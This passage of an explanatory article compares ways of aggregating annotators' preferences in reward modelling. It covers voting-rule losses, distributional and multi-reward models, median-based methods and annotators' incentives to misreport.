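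Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, had to name a favourite colour. They simulated the five annotators from the earlier example, with colours in place of responses. RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the Borda winner, and an algorithm similar to Nash learning gave nearly all of it to the majority's favourite. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other algorithm produced each colour about a third of the time. That algorithm took its vote shares directly from the data. The test therefore shows that training can reach a maximal lottery, but it doesn't show that a learned preference model would be accurate enough.

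### Losses that target a voting rule

A developer can also keep a single score and change the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose one loss based on the Kemeny ranking, which is the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements. For a recorded choice of $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r(y^+)-r(y^-)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is a smoothing parameter. As it approaches zero, the loss approaches 0 for a correctly ordered pair and 1 for a wrongly ordered one, so the total loss approaches the number of disagreements.

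If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking and the rewards are unrestricted, this limit recovers that ranking from individual labels, however often each pair appears. In example one, the reward peaks at 0 in any number of dimensions. If the majority preferences form a cycle, pair frequencies matter again. The Bradley-Terry loss gives $p$, $q$ and $r$ equal rewards, which count as 1.5 expected disagreements over the three pairs under a Kemeny loss. Each of the three rankings that reverse just one majority has 1.33. These rankings tie when the pairs are equally common, but if one pair is less common than the others, the best ranking reverses the majority on that pair.

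The loss is also harder to minimise. It isn't convex, and when $\tau$ is small its slope is close to zero for any pair with a large reward gap. Training may therefore fail to correct a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a large margin.

An and colleagues present a second loss as a smooth version of Copeland's rule. With $\Delta=r(y^+)-r(y^-)$, it is

$$-\tanh\!\Big[b\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

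They prove that it favours the majority's choice for a single pair, but this does not make it equivalent to Copeland's rule over a whole list. If $\lambda$ is very small, the reward gaps become large and the first term depends only on whether each judgement agrees with the ranking, so the total counts disagreements, as Kemeny's rule does. If $\lambda$ is very large, the gaps become small and the first term is nearly a straight line, so minimising the loss is a least-squares fit to the margins. This gives the Borda order when all pairs are equally common. With the eleven annotators above, both extremes put $d$ first, whereas Copeland's rule ties $a$ and $c$ for first, with two wins each to one for $d$.

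An and colleagues tested both losses on five to nine synthetic options, with one free score per option and no language model. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. The other loss being tested reliably found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority winner, but Kemeny's rule also ranks such a winner first, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two rules.

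### Reporting a spread as well as a score

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model but gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the predicted share of votes for $y$ over $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

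where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

The method has to infer the spread of scores from many comparisons, because one pair of responses is not enough to determine it. For example, a 60% vote is consistent with a gap of 0.25 between the means and a combined standard deviation of 1, but also with a gap of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The method also cannot separate differences in taste from careless labelling, and it assumes that the scores of two responses are independent draws, which is usually false when tastes differ.

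The developer must then decide how to use the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest ranking responses by a low percentile of their distributions, which penalises responses that some people or some criteria rate badly. They tried this with the first percentile on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| Model and score | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
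|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the mean score was used, both new models ranked harmful responses higher more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement comes from using a low percentile of the scores instead, which penalises responses that are helpful but harmful.

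In the spatial picture, a low enough percentile represents the annotator whose ideal point is furthest from the response. If the model recovered everyone's distances correctly, the score would peak at the centre of the smallest ball containing all the ideal points, which is 10 in example one and (2, 1.5) in example two. Comparisons alone don't reveal those distances, so a real model may peak elsewhere.

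### Keeping several rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models with weights $\alpha_j$. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour $y$ equals the share of annotators who do:

$$\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\big]=P(y\succ y').$$

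Three equally weighted rewards, one for each annotator's ranking, satisfy this for the cycle in example two. Each reward is consistent, and together they reproduce the two-to-one votes that a single reward would not show.

The set of rewards doesn't have to grow with the population. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on each pair would be $P(1-P)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 rewards therefore achieves an average squared error of 0.01 or less. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP. Their practical method trains the rewards one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and readjusts the weights after each step. It needs several annotators per pair, and the training compute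 grows with the number of rewards.

They fitted sets of up to eight rewards, based on Llama 3 8B, to four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four rewards were often enough to beat the best possible single reward on new prompts. But this benchmark assigns all of a single reward's vote to one response, so its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair that splits 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has no error on that pair. The result shows that a few rankings can represent a divided population, but not that they predict vote shares better than an ordinary reward model.

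Calibration on pairs also doesn't determine people's favourite responses. If half the annotators rank three responses $x, y, z$ and half rank them $z, y, x$, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them $y, x, z$ and half $z, x, y$. A developer could therefore fit two rewards to the first population that follow the second pair of rankings, and they would be perfectly calibrated. Neither would put $x$ first, although it is the favourite of half the annotators. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that identifying favourites would require richer questions, such as asking for the best of several responses.

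They also worry about extreme rewards, and prove a bound on the total weight of outliers. The bound is weak when opinion is divided. In MultiPref, on average 63% of annotators chose the majority's response, so even the best single reward disagrees with about 37% of judgements. The theorem defines an outlier as a reward whose disagreement rate is at least some multiple of that. If the multiple is three, the threshold is above 100%, so no reward can be an outlier. If it is two, the theorem allows every reward to be one.

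Finally, the developer must decide how to use the set of rewards. A chatbot could show the user several answers, merge them into one, let the user choose a perspective, or pick a reward at random according to the weights. If 60% of annotators prefer the blunt reply, random selection gives it about 60% of the time, whereas a maximal lottery always gives it.

### Deciding one attribute at a time

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle proposed a different way to avoid cycles. According to an online summary of his *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), the group votes on one dimension at a time and reaches the median on each. Political scientists call such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium because the voting procedure makes it stable, which majority preference alone would not.

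The outcome in example two is A's ideal point, (0,0), as an earlier section showed, but rotating the axes moves it. The average outcome over all rotations is the strong point, (0.82, 0.89), because the earlier integral for the strong point sums the medians in all directions, and each pair of perpendicular directions is one possible choice of axes.

With three or more attributes, taking the median of each one can produce a result that is worse for everyone than an available alternative. Three annotators might each want one unit of a different attribute, say humour, citations or worked examples, and none of the other two. Two of the three want none of any given attribute, so the median is zero on all of them. Yet all three annotators would prefer a third of a unit of each, which is 0.82 from each annotator's ideal instead of 1. With only two attributes and an odd number of annotators, the median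 is always in the Pareto set.

Some developers train reward models that score each attribute separately, then add the scores using fixed weights. If annotators judge each attribute on its own, without noise and over a wide, even range, each score peaks at that attribute's median. If every combination of attributes is also possible, the weighted sum peaks at the outcome of Shepsle's procedure for any positive weights. In example one, this method moves the peak back to 0, because each score is fitted along a single dimension. Trimming the range of one attribute can still move its peak, and the developer chooses which attributes to score. If some combinations are impossible, such as a very short answer with many details, the weights determine the compromise.

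### Resisting strategic labelling

Medians also limit what annotators can gain by lying. In example one, suppose annotators report their ideal points and the developer uses the mean of those reports, 5.71. If the annotator at 20 claims to want 120, the mean becomes 20, which is that annotator's true ideal point. With the median, no claim by this annotator can move the outcome above 0.

The median on each attribute has the same protection if preferences are Euclidean. Someone above the median on an attribute can change it only by reporting a position below it, which moves the outcome further from them. Groups can still benefit from lying together. In example two, if B and C both claim to want (1,1), the outcome moves from (0,0) to (1,1), which they both prefer. To estimate the ideal points from pairwise labels alone, a developer would also need to know who made each choice, and annotators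 could try to distort those estimates.

The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the ideal points, doesn't depend on the axes. Each annotator pulls on it equally hard from any distance, so claiming to be further away in the same direction doesn't move it. Annotators can still gain by misreporting the direction. In example two, B can move the outcome from (0.70, 0.75) to (0.79, 0.99) by claiming to want the second point. This reduces the outcome's distance from B's true ideal point only slightly, from 3.39 units to 3.36.

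Picking an annotator at random and using their favourite response gives nobody a reason to lie. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and no restriction on preferences, only methods of this kind both remove the incentive to lie and always choose a response that everyone ranks first when there is one. Maximal lotteries also choose unanimous favourites, but they don't work by picking a random annotator, so annotators can sometimes gain by lying. Selecting at random from a calibrated set of rewards resembles picking a random annotator, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody gains by lying, because the responses that the fitted rewards score highest may not be the annotators' favourites.

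An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for learned voting rules. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions measure a bidder's regret, the most that the bidder could gain by misreporting while everyone else's bids stay the same, and penalise it during training. A developer could calculate regret for annotators too. An and Du warn that a weak search for profitable lies underestimates regret, so a rule can appear safe in training and still reward someone who searches harder.
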